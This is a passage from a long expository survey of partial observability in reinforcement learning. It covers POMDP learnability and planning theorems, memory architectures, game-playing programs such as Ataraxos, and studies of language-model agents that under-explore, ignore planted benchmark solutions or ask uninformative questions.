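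A single observation may not be enough to tell the states apart, especially if there are more states than possible observations. Liu and colleagues therefore also allow the evidence to be spread over the next m observations, but the number of episodes needed then grows exponentially with m. For example, suppose the agent trying to open the lock learns only after every fifth action whether it is still in the good state. It then has to find the combination in four blocks of five actions, each with 4^5 = 1,024 possibilities, which takes at most 4,096 attempts. If it learns only after every tenth action, it may need about 2.1 million.

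Chen and colleagues show that much of this difficulty is unavoidable. When the evidence takes m steps to arrive, the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as A^(m−1), and the best known algorithms need A^m. The number also grows with 1/α², so halving α roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed.

### Sensors that make planning easier

Golowich and colleagues looked for a similar condition for planning. In the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs, the agent receives no information about the state, so they assumed that the observations are always at least somewhat informative. They made no assumption about how the state changes.

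Their condition, observability, compares two beliefs p and q with the distributions of observations they lead to, Kp and Kq. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for every pair of beliefs at every step,

‖Kp − Kq‖₁ ≥ γ ‖p − q‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. (This γ is not the discount factor.) In words, if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least γ times as much.

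If p gives the good state a probability of 0.9 and q gives it 0.4, the beliefs differ by 0.5 on each state, or 1.0 in total. The 85% sensor reports "good" with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78 under p and 0.43 under q. These predictions differ by 0.35 on each report, or 0.7 in total. The ratio of the two totals is the same for any other pair of beliefs, so γ = 0.7.

The condition has to hold for beliefs, not just for pairs of states. Suppose there are four observations, a, b, c and d, and four states. State 1 produces a or b with equal probability, state 2 produces c or d, state 3 produces a or c, and state 4 produces b or d. Any two states have clearly different distributions of observations. But a belief split evenly between states 1 and 2 gives all four observations equal probability, and so does a belief split evenly between states 3 and 4. Golowich and colleagues prove that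 planning can remain hard if the sensor separates only pairs of states.

Observability helps because the agent's initial belief soon stops mattering. If two agents start with different beliefs but then see the same observations, their beliefs converge exponentially fast on average. A planner can therefore use only a short window of recent actions and observations. The theorem guarantees that a window proportional to 1/γ⁴ is long enough. That window is about 30 times as long for a 65% sensor, for which γ is 0.3, as for an 85% sensor.

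Dobson and colleagues propose a weaker condition, decodability. A decoder is a rule, possibly random, for guessing the state from the latest observation alone. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ at every step, whatever the true state is. For the 85% sensor, the best decoder returns the sensor's reading, so ρ = 0.85.

| Accuracy of a two-state sensor | γ (observability) | ρ (decodability) |
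|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0.5 |

Every γ-observable POMDP is also decodable, with ρ at least γ²/9. Decodability is also easier to check, because finding the best ρ for a given sensor takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

To see why decodability helps, suppose the agent runs the decoder at every step. Each guess may be wrong, but with ρ = 0.85 the chance of five wrong guesses in a row is less than 1 in 10,000. If the agent knew which recent guess was right, it could treat that state as certain, run the Bayes filter forward from there and ignore everything earlier.

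The agent doesn't know which guess was right, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible number of steps since the last correct guess. Together with the most recent actions, observations and guesses, these probabilities are enough to reconstruct the agent's belief almost exactly. The planner only has to look back L steps, where L grows with the logarithm of the horizon. It can therefore use a grid over L probabilities instead of a grid over the probabilities of every hidden state, which avoids the curse of dimensionality. It also avoids the curse of history, because L is much shorter than the full history.

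Under either condition, for a fixed γ or ρ, a planner can get within any chosen distance ε of the best value in quasipolynomial time. This means that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, as in n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. Taking logarithms to base 2, for n = 100:

- n³ is 1 million.
- n^(log n) is about 2 × 10^13.
- 2^n is about 10^30.

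Golowich and colleagues also prove that no planner can do substantially better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain standard logic problems take exponential time. The same limit applies to decodable POMDPs because they include the observable ones.

The bottom row of the table shows that decodability makes planning easier but not learning. With two hidden states, a sensor that carries no information still has ρ = 0.5, because a coin toss identifies the state half the time. The lock without a click is therefore decodable, and the planning theorem applies to it, but an agent that doesn't know the combination may still need 10^12 attempts. With S hidden states, a sensor that carries no information has a ρ of only 1/S, and the guaranteed planning time becomes exponential in S.

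### How far the theorems reach

A hardness result means that no algorithm can solve every problem of a given kind efficiently, but a particular problem, or even a typical one, may still be easy. The tiger problem has infinitely many possible beliefs, but a good agent reaches only a few of them. Researchers found a very good approximate solution to the hallway problem in the 1990s, despite its 14 trillion grid points. Liu and colleagues list poker, StarCraft and some robotics tasks among the partially observable problems where trained agents have succeeded.

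The lock is more useful as a guide to which tasks will be difficult. A task is difficult when an early mistake doesn't show until much later, such as when a robot leaves out a washer and the pump leaks only after assembly. A pressure test halfway through would help in the same way as a click from the lock. Golowich and colleagues make a similar point about sensors, noting that a designer often can't change how a system behaves but can often measure it better.

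The conditions that make planning easier are also more demanding than they may seem. Two states that differ only in what is inside a closed dishwasher produce the same camera image, so γ is 0 and the observability theorem no longer applies. Decodability allows some ambiguity, but if m states look identical, ρ can be at most 1/m. If each of ten dishes may or may not be in the dishwasher, 1,024 states look identical, so 1/ρ is at least 1,024, and the exponent in the guaranteed running time is proportional to 1/ρ. The modeller can leave out details that don't affect the task, but only if someone knows which details those are.

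Even when ρ is high, the algorithm is more useful for proving the theorem than for running on a robot. One example is a problem about as small as the tiger problem, with two states, three actions, two observations and a sensor that is right 85% of the time at every step. Each step gives at most 1 point. To get within 1 point of the best total over 100 steps, the planner of Dobson and colleagues looks back 25 steps. Its table allows for more than 10^26 different recent histories, whereas an ordinary belief for the same problem is a single number between 0 and 1.

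All of these guarantees, for both learning and planning, assume finite sets of states, actions and observations. The planning results also assume that the planner knows T and O exactly. A household robot meets neither assumption, because its arm movements vary continuously and it doesn't know the exact transition probabilities of a kitchen. The theorems therefore neither guarantee that such a robot will work nor rule it out. If it does work, that is probably because its tasks have helpful features, such as mistakes that show up quickly, which other tasks with hidden state may lack.

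## Agents trained to remember and to infer what opponents hide

To compute a belief, an agent needs a list of the possible states and the probabilities T and O. Designers of robots and game-playing agents rarely have all of these in a usable form, so they usually train a neural network to compress the history into a fixed-length list of numbers, which the policy uses in place of a belief. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this compression a memory function and its output the memory state.

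The designer doesn't specify what the numbers represent. In the tiger problem, a single number would be enough, namely how many more growls came from one side than the other, but the network has to learn from its rewards that this difference matters and the order of the growls doesn't.

### Ways of carrying the past forward

A network that receives a stack of recent observations, like the Atari agent's four frames, doesn't have to learn what to store, because the designer has decided how far back the stack goes.

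A recurrent network updates its memory state at every step:

m_t = μ(o_t, a_t, m_{t−1})

The Bayes filter has the same form, but T and O determine its calculation, whereas a recurrent network has to learn μ. During training, the algorithm traces each error back through earlier steps to find which stored numbers contributed to it, usually for only a limited number of steps to save computer memory. If the limit is 128 steps, an error at step 200 can't directly train the network to store something it saw at step 1.

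A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has direct access to every observation within a window of its history. Within that window, it can use a clue from 100 steps ago about as easily as one from the last step, but it has no access to anything earlier. Transformer-XL, one of the algorithms that Tao and colleagues tested, also stores some of its internal calculations from the previous window, so it can use information from further back.

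When rewards are rare, a network that learns only from them gets little information to learn from. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, addresses this by learning a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The model updates its memory state in the same two steps used to update a belief. It first predicts the next memory state from the current one and the action, then corrects that prediction using the new image. Because the model learns from predicting every image, it can learn a lot before the agent receives any reward.

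Dreamer then trains its policy inside the model, on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. In 2025 Hafner and colleagues reported that it had learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes a long series of preparatory steps, without any human demonstrations. The risk is that a policy trained on imagined experience also learns from the model's mistakes. (Some of the robot models described later apply the same idea to video.)

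### Remembering a clue and crediting an action

An agent with a perfect memory can still fail to learn a task with hidden state, because it also has to work out which of its actions led to the reward.

The T-Maze, a standard test since 2001, is difficult only because it requires memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign it won't see again shows whether the reward will be up or down at the far end. In the version that Tao and colleagues use, the correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong turn gives −0.1, so an agent that has forgotten the sign averages 1.95. The reward arrives right after the turn, so it is obvious which action earned it.

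Now suppose the sign is off to one side, and the agent has to step away from the corridor to read it. That step comes at the start, but the reward comes only at the end of the corridor, and any action in between could also have earned it. In 2023 Tianwei Ni and colleagues tested both kinds of task and found that transformers could remember an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but were no better than recurrent networks at crediting an early action for a later reward.

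The two difficulties also make each other harder to overcome. The agent doesn't benefit from reading the sign until it can remember it, and it gets no practice at remembering the sign until it reads it.

### Training with information the agent won't have

A simulator always has the full state, even if the agent never sees it. Designers can use this privileged information during training, as long as the finished policy doesn't depend on it.

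The best-known examples are legged robots. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in two stages. First they trained a controller, the teacher, in simulation, where it received the exact shape of the ground, the friction under each foot and the forces on the robot's body. Then they trained a second controller, the student, to copy the teacher's actions using only recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. A foot that stops earlier than expected has probably hit a step, and a foot that slides is probably on something slippery, so the student could learn to infer the teacher's extra information from those readings.

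The researchers installed only the student on the real robot. The robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water, although the simulator had none of these. A later version combined this sense of touch with cameras and laser scanners, which can give false readings in snow or tall grass. It completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers.

The tiger problem shows a weakness of this method. A teacher that can see the tiger opens the safe door at once and never listens. A student that copies it never listens either, so it opens a door at random and its expected reward is −45. Copying works for walking because the robot learns about the ground just by walking on it. It works much less well when the agent has to take separate actions to get information.

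Designers can instead give the privileged information to a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is used only during training. The policy then learns from the results of its own actions, so it can in principle learn to listen. But a critic that receives only the true state gives the same estimate before and after a growl, because listening doesn't move the tiger. If the algorithm judges an action by the change in the critic's estimate, listening appears to lose 1 point and gain nothing. Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato showed in 2022 that the critic needs the agent's history as well as the true state to avoid this bias.

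### Measuring whether memory helps

Researchers often test memory by hiding part of the state and checking whether an agent with memory scores better than one without. Tao and colleagues found that this test can be misleading. In simulated walking tasks, a recurrent network that received only positions sometimes outscored a memoryless network that received both positions and velocities. Recovering the missing velocities can't explain the higher score, because the memoryless network already had them. The recurrent architecture was probably just better suited to the task.

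They therefore propose that a benchmark should use only memory-improvable tasks, meaning tasks where an agent with more information about the state scores higher than an agent with less, with everything else kept as similar as possible. To measure this gap in scores, they usually train one memoryless algorithm twice, once with the ordinary observations to get the floor and once with fuller information to get the ceiling. They then train an algorithm with memory on only the ordinary observations and measure how much of the gap it closes.

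Their benchmark, POBAX, consists of tasks with such a gap:

| Task | What the agent has to remember or infer |
|---|---|
| T-Maze | The sign at the start of the corridor |
| RockSample | Which rocks are valuable, from a sensor that is less accurate at a distance |
| Battleship | Where it has already fired, and where the ships are |
| Walker and HalfCheetah, velocities only | The positions of the body and joints |
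| Ant and HalfCheetah, from images | Speeds, and body parts that are out of sight |
| Two grid mazes | Where it is, when it sees only a patch of 3 by 2 squares |
| Crafter without the inventory | What it is carrying, and its own condition |

An agent with memory can't always match one that sees everything. In Battleship, the four ships cover 14 squares, so an agent that could see them would need only 14 shots. Even with perfect memory, a player who can't see the ships has to search for them. Tao and colleagues therefore set the performance ceiling for Battleship at the average score of a program that calculates where the ships are likely to be.

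The researchers tested Transformer-XL and two recurrent algorithms, repeating each experiment 30 times. All three algorithms did better than the memoryless agent but worse than the better-informed one. They failed outright on a third maze, which the researchers left out of the benchmark because it was unsolved. In that maze the agent must work out where it is, explore a large area and learn from very rare rewards, so memory alone doesn't explain the failure.

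A low score may also reflect poor tuning. An earlier benchmark suggested that memory didn't help in Battleship, but Tao and colleagues attribute that result to training settings that nobody had adjusted for the task. Even in the two POBAX mazes, agents needed 256 and 512 copies of the environment running in parallel to learn properly. The networks were fairly small and learned each task from scratch, so the results don't show what a much larger model could do.

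### Does reward teach an agent the state?

An agent that earns a high reward may have learned to track the hidden state, or it may have found a shortcut. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with finite automata, simple machines that move between a few internal states as they read symbols. The agent sees every symbol but not the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random.

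One of the machines reads 0s and 1s and accepts if the number of 1s is even. The best possible agent succeeds 75% of the time, because it always wins if it controls the last symbol and wins half the time if it doesn't. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 67% as often as the best agent.

The symbols determine the state exactly, so there is no lasting uncertainty. Allchin points out that the agent therefore only has to compute the state and remember it, which differs from tracking a belief in a POMDP. A recurrent network could do this perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers, even for sequences four times as long as those in training.

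The same kind of network often failed when reward was its only training signal. Allchin checked the network's memory with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the machine's state from the network's internal numbers. With A2C, a fairly basic learning algorithm, the agent did no better than random play on the even-or-odd machine, and the probe did no better than guessing. Five times as much training made no difference. With PPO, a stronger and widely used algorithm, the agent reached about 80% of the best possible score and learned part of the state.

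The difficulty is probably credit assignment, or working out which actions affected the result. A single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, regardless of what the agent did before it. Until the agent reacts to later symbols, an action with ten steps left can affect the result only if the agent also controls all ten, which happens in about one in 1,000 episodes.

Machines of this kind are like a light with one toggle button, where you have to count every press to know whether the light is on. With separate on and off buttons, only the last press matters. The toggle is a permutation automaton, in which no symbol ever takes two different states to the same next state, so later inputs never erase the effect of earlier ones. Allchin generated 153 new automata at random and trained agents on each using PPO. The agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata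 and in 20 of the 50 others.

Only 2 of those 106 failures came with at least 85% of the best possible reward, so for most of these machines a good score was decent evidence that the agent had learned the state. A poor score was harder to interpret. On one task, the probe could read the state easily but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward, so it had the information and still chose badly.

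Better observations helped a great deal on a counting task that PPO often failed to learn. Allchin added a signal that revealed the state on 10% of steps and was noise on the rest. The agent then reached 90% of the best reward, or 93% if it also had to predict the signal. When the signal was pure noise, predicting it gave the agent nothing to learn from. This supports the idea behind Dreamer, but only when the observations carry some information about the state.

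These machines are small and artificial. Allchin extracted seven others from real business and hospital records, and all seven were learnable. But a machine that checks the last digit of a product barcode was not learnable, and the probe did no better than chance on it.

### What the other player would have done

An opponent hides cards or pieces on purpose and changes tactics in response to the agent's, unlike a fixed machine, whose state is hidden only by accident.

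In a very small poker game, two players, A and B, each put one chip in the pot. A gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and B always gets a queen. A can either bet two more chips or show the cards straight away, in which case the higher card wins. If A bets, B can either fold and lose one chip or call by adding two chips, in which case the higher card wins.

A should always bet with a king. The question is how often to bluff with a jack:

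| How often A bets with a jack | B's best reply to a bet | A's average winnings per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 0 |
| Half the time | Either | 0.5 chips |
| Always | Call | 0 |

Suppose B faces a bet. Calling loses 3 chips if A never bluffs, but breaks even on average if A always bluffs. B sees the same thing in both cases, and A may be holding a king in both, but the value of calling depends on what A would have done with a jack. B also needs an estimate of A's policy to apply the Bayes filter, because that policy determines how likely A is to bet with each card.

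A's own hands are linked in the same way. If A never bluffs, B folds and the king wins only one chip. Bluffing with the jack makes B more willing to call, which makes the king worth more. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with chess and Go, where a player can choose the move that leads to the most valuable position.

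The table also shows why good play has to be random. Either fixed rule for the jack earns A nothing against an opponent who has worked it out. If A bluffs at random half the time, A wins half a chip per deal whatever B does, even if B knows A's exact policy. In an ordinary POMDP, nobody is trying to predict the agent, so there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

Agents that learn by playing against copies of themselves have trouble learning to randomise. If A never bluffs, B learns to fold when A bets. A then learns to bluff every time, B learns to call, A stops bluffing, and the cycle repeats.

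### Why the poker programs stopped at poker

DeepStack and Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player Texas hold'em around 2017, dealt with these links between hands directly. They planned using the information visible to both players and the probability of every hand each player might hold, and worked out what to do with all those hands at once.

A player's two private cards in Texas hold'em make one of 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 hands, which is few enough to list. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, and wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Players can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are, until an attack reveals both pieces involved. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and a computer that processed a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to list them all.

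Sokota and colleagues explain that the poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they are practical only when that amount is small. Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, gives the same explanation in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

The first strong Stratego program avoided the problem by not searching. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced this program, DeepNash, which learned from scratch by self-play. Its training method changed the game slightly to keep the strategies from cycling. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, each round of training added a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, found a solution to the modified game, and used that solution as the reference for the next round.

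Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, give this result less weight because most strong players had left Gravon by then and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

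### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

The program that Sokota and colleagues built, Ataraxos, does search, but it samples possible arrangements instead of listing them. It has three parts.

One network arranges the pieces, and another, the policy and value network, chooses moves and estimates the chance of winning. They learned from 163 million games of self-play. After each batch of games, the algorithm made decisions that led to wins more likely, while a penalty pulled the policy back towards random play. Both the penalty and the size of the changes started large and shrank over time. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

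**A belief network** estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It learned from self-play games, which record the true identity of every piece, including those hidden from a player during the game. It guesses the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, so if it has already placed the opponent's only marshal, it won't place another. By repeating this process, Ataraxos can generate any number of plausible arrangements without considering all 10^33.

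**Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of arrangements from the belief network. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, plays on for up to 40 moves using its own policy for both sides, and averages the estimated chances of winning. It then makes one more small learning update, for this decision only, and picks its move at random according to the updated probabilities. With the settings used for the match, it played out 1,000 continuations per move in about 1.3 seconds.

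The researchers used Elo, the rating system from chess, to measure how much search improved play. The move network alone scored 2,095, and the full search scored 2,218, a difference that would normally mean winning about two thirds of the time. The search scored 2,148 when it used a belief based on random play instead of the learned one. Most of the playing strength therefore came from self-play, and the belief network added a little more.

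When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's original policy, the score fell to 1,733, far worse than not searching. The search exploited quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share. The belief network learned how Ataraxos arranges and moves its pieces, so it can also be wrong about a human who plays differently. The researchers added random disruption during its training to help it handle unfamiliar positions better.

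Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other player. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) dates the games to July 2025 and their publication in *Nature* to 1 October 2026. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Games against one opponent can't rule out an exploitable flaw, but these conditions made him more likely to find one. In demonstration games at the world championship soon afterwards, Ataraxos beat a range of other players 38–2.

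Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, against an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Part of the saving came from faster software, and Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games. Its methods aren't specific to Stratego. They also produced record results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Search is improving in other ways too. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro as the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board.

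### A general hidden in the fog

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) got similar results in a faster game without using a belief network or search. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the squares they own and those next to them, plus a scoreboard of both players' total land and troops. Both players move simultaneously every half second.

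The agent beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18, counting games up to 20 September 2026. It is almost certainly better than the first player. The evidence that it is better than the second is weaker, because if they were equally good, the agent would still win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The agent also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public site.

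The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward only for winning or losing. This didn't work at first, because the generals start at least 17 steps apart and an untrained agent almost never finds its opponent's general. The researchers therefore started the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

Part of the network behaves somewhat like a belief about where the enemy general is, although the agent wasn't explicitly trained to form one. Straka and colleagues divided the board into 64 patches and recorded which patch one component of the network attended to most. On turns when the agent had met enemy troops but not yet seen the general, the component picked the general's patch 32% of the time and came within one patch of it 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. The researchers chose this component from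 56 because it located the general best, and they didn't test whether the agent's moves depend on it. Still, the agent seems to have learned something about the hidden state from reward alone, as some of Allchin's machines did.

Neither program had to learn by itself what to remember. The Generals.io agent's input includes the last 512 turns of the opponent's scoreboard totals and the enemy general's position once the agent has seen it. Ataraxos also gets its history as ready-made features, and Sokota and colleagues report that networks that learn across time didn't improve its self-play training enough to justify the extra computation. These inputs are more elaborate versions of Atari's stacked frames. Both programs show that agents can infer what an opponent is hiding, but they provide less evidence about whether an agent can work out for itself which parts of a long history matter.

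According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradient methods in games like these. Policy gradient methods make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Both programs use such methods, with some protection against predictable play, which is evidence against that assumption.

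### The simulator behind the results

Both programs depended on fixed, known rules and on a simulator that could apply them exactly and quickly. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion moves in a week, which would take about 6,600 years at one move per second. The Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in it, every square matched the original on every turn.

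Besides being fast, a simulator records the hidden state, which the belief network and the ANYmal teacher both needed for training. It can also start from any position, so Ataraxos can try a move in hundreds of imagined arrangements before playing it. An agent in the real world usually can't record the hidden state or start from any position it chooses.

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect if the agent can correct itself as it goes, as walking robots do. People are harder to simulate than the ground a robot walks on. According to Clubic, programs have beaten world champions at bridge only in a simplified version that leaves out the bidding, when partners exchange information about their cards. In Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances, Meta's program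 Cicero reached the top 10% of an online league in 2022 but was not clearly better than the best humans. The rules of Diplomacy don't determine what a player will say or whether a promise is sincere, so Meta also had to train Cicero on human players' messages.

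## Language-model agents in partly hidden environments

Language-model agents mostly work in settings that have no fast, exact simulator, such as a company's code, live websites, or conversations with customers. Much of the state is hidden from them. A coding agent hasn't read most of the files in the project, and a customer-service agent doesn't know what the customer has already tried. General knowledge from training lets an agent guess some of what it can't see, such as what a file called "config" probably contains. The agent has to find out the rest by looking or asking, and then remember it.

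### A text record instead of a belief

At each step, the harness gives the model a text containing its instructions, its past actions and their results. The model writes its next action, and the harness carries it out and adds the action and its result to the text for the next step. The model keeps no memory between steps, and it never receives a list of possible states with a probability for each. If the record of actions and results grows too long for the model to take in, the harness has to cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary.

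Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that this is a design flaw that better reasoning won't fix. Suppose one agent in the tiger problem hears growls from the left, right, left and left, and another hears just two growls from the left. Both should be 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, so both should do the same thing. But their records are different texts, and a language model's output depends on the exact text, so they may act differently. Different formatting or an irrelevant remark could also change the action, although neither is evidence of where the tiger is.

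However, a complete record contains everything a belief does, as Chattopadhayay and Halder accept. A good enough model could treat the two records alike, and it can write out a belief while it reasons. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) found in *ABBEL* that models with the full record often began their reasoning by describing what they knew so far, without being prompted to. A record is also safer when the agent has misunderstood its environment. If the agent learns halfway through that a sensor is broken, it can go back and ignore that sensor's readings, which it usually can't do if it has kept only a belief.

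The argument therefore depends on how well models use their records in practice. In 2026, researchers described four ways in which models use their records badly or fail to collect the information.

### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three standard tests for agents. They put a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder in Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and in SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars, the researchers added a command to the help text with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

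They ran three models ten times on each task. They counted how often the solution appeared in something the agent had read, and how often the agent then did anything with it, such as opening the file:

| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

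The ranges cover the three models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most extreme case: it encountered the AppWorld note in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. Its success rate was 43.1% with the solutions planted and 40.5% without them.

Some of the results fit inattention better than a deliberate choice not to use the file. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that the agents thought using it would be cheating, or suspected a test. When gpt-oss-120b had more room to reason on Terminal-Bench, the share of seen solutions that it used rose from 18% to 46%, but extra reasoning made almost no difference on AppWorld. The instructions that most increased agents' use of planted solutions also gave the best scores on the original Terminal-Bench tasks, which had no planted solutions.

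Giving agents a dedicated file editor on SWE-bench raised their scores but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit, whereas agents with only a command line have to look around first. Even with the most favourable tools, reasoning budget and instructions, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

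Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader mix, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions planted. The copy trained on AppWorld solved more tasks on a single attempt, 44.2% against 34.5%, but used the planted solution less often. Within ten attempts it solved fewer tasks, 65.8% against 69.0%, because its attempts were too similar to one another.

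### Exploring too little

Those agents had a task to complete, which might explain why they didn't look around. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents only to explore. They placed the agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and told them to find out as much as they could in at most 100 steps. For each world, the researchers had listed the places, objects and possible interactions that a competent explorer should discover, and they measured an agent's coverage as the share of this list that it found.

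Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 28.5% coverage. After reinforcement learning with a reward for completing tasks, its coverage fell to 18.8%, mostly because it explored the laboratory and the crafting game less. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6%, and in the household it stopped after about 12 steps instead of 37. A reward for finishing tasks gives an agent no reason to look at anything the training tasks don't require.

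Not all language models share this weakness. In the same test, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%. The small models' results show how narrow training can affect a model with limited ability, but they are poor evidence about the strongest agents.

An agent can do worse with notes from poor exploration than with no notes at all. The researchers gave each explorer's notes to the same small agent and measured its success rate on tasks in that world. Claude's notes raised the rate by 8.6 percentage points on average. Notes from the small open models lowered it by between 0.7 and 2.2 points, apparently because they were repetitive or incomplete.

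To encourage exploration, Ye and colleagues then added one training run that rewarded the agent's coverage for every five training runs on a task. Qwen3-4B's task success rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2%, and to 79.5% if it could explore before starting. It also got stuck less, with the share of repeated actions in failed runs falling from 63% to 25%. The method requires someone to list in advance what there is to find, which is feasible for a simulated house but much harder for an unfamiliar company's computer network.

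### Questions that teach the agent nothing

An agent that asks questions has to choose informative ones and update its beliefs correctly when the answers arrive. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that each skill is hard to learn without the other. If the agent makes poor use of answers, a good question earns no more reward than a bad one, so training doesn't favour good questions. If the agent asks bad questions, it gets little practice at using good answers. They call this information self-locking. The agent in the T-Maze has the same difficulty when the sign is off to one side.

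They define the two skills precisely:

- I is the amount by which the agent's questions would raise the probability of the right answer, on average, if a perfect Bayesian processed the replies.
- C is the average total of all the increases in the agent's own confidence in the right answer over an episode.

When both are low, they prove that one training update of size η can improve them by at most roughly:

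ΔI ≤ η α C

ΔC ≤ η (β₁ I + β₂ C)

Here α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If C is near zero, the agent's questions hardly improve, and if both are near zero, neither skill improves much. The proof rests on several simplifying assumptions, and it shows that the agent will be slow to escape but does not rule out escape.

Their clearest experiment used MediQ, in which an agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses an answer to a medical question. To test how much the agent relied on the patient, the researchers replaced every reply with "Unknown":

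| | Normal replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training raised the agent's score from 41% to 61% when the patient answered its questions, and by about 25 points when the patient revealed nothing. The agent had become much better at guessing from the opening description, which alone could account for its improvement. Anyone who saw only the first result would probably have concluded that the agent had learned to question patients.

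The researchers' remedy relies on it often being easy to tell whether a question was useful. For example, a question was not useful if the patient replied "I cannot answer this question". During training, they shift credit within each episode from useless steps to useful ones, without changing the final reward. On a task where the agent has to work out a user's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 18% with ordinary training to 80%. On a difficult troubleshooting task, it rose from 21% to 42%. These figures come from the full version of the method, which also gives credit for belief updates that move towards the right answer, so the trainer has to know that answer.

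### Better actions that the agent doesn't take

An agent may also have the information it needs and still choose badly. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open models, using mazes on a 5 by 5 grid and the simulated shop WebShop. In the maze, the agent sees only the four squares next to it, but its earlier observations stay in its record. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 13% of mazes, and in 81% of mazes it went back and forth between the same two actions at some point.

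The researchers trained a probe, like Allchin's, to predict from the model's internal numbers which available action was best. They then compared the probe's choice with the agent's:

| | Agent wrong, probe right | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| WebShop | 40–44% of decisions | 8–13% |

The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so its success shows only that the information was present and that a simple calculation could extract it. It doesn't show that the model had worked out the best action and then overlooked it. To test whether the information could influence the agent's choices, the researchers altered the model's internal numbers while the agent was running.

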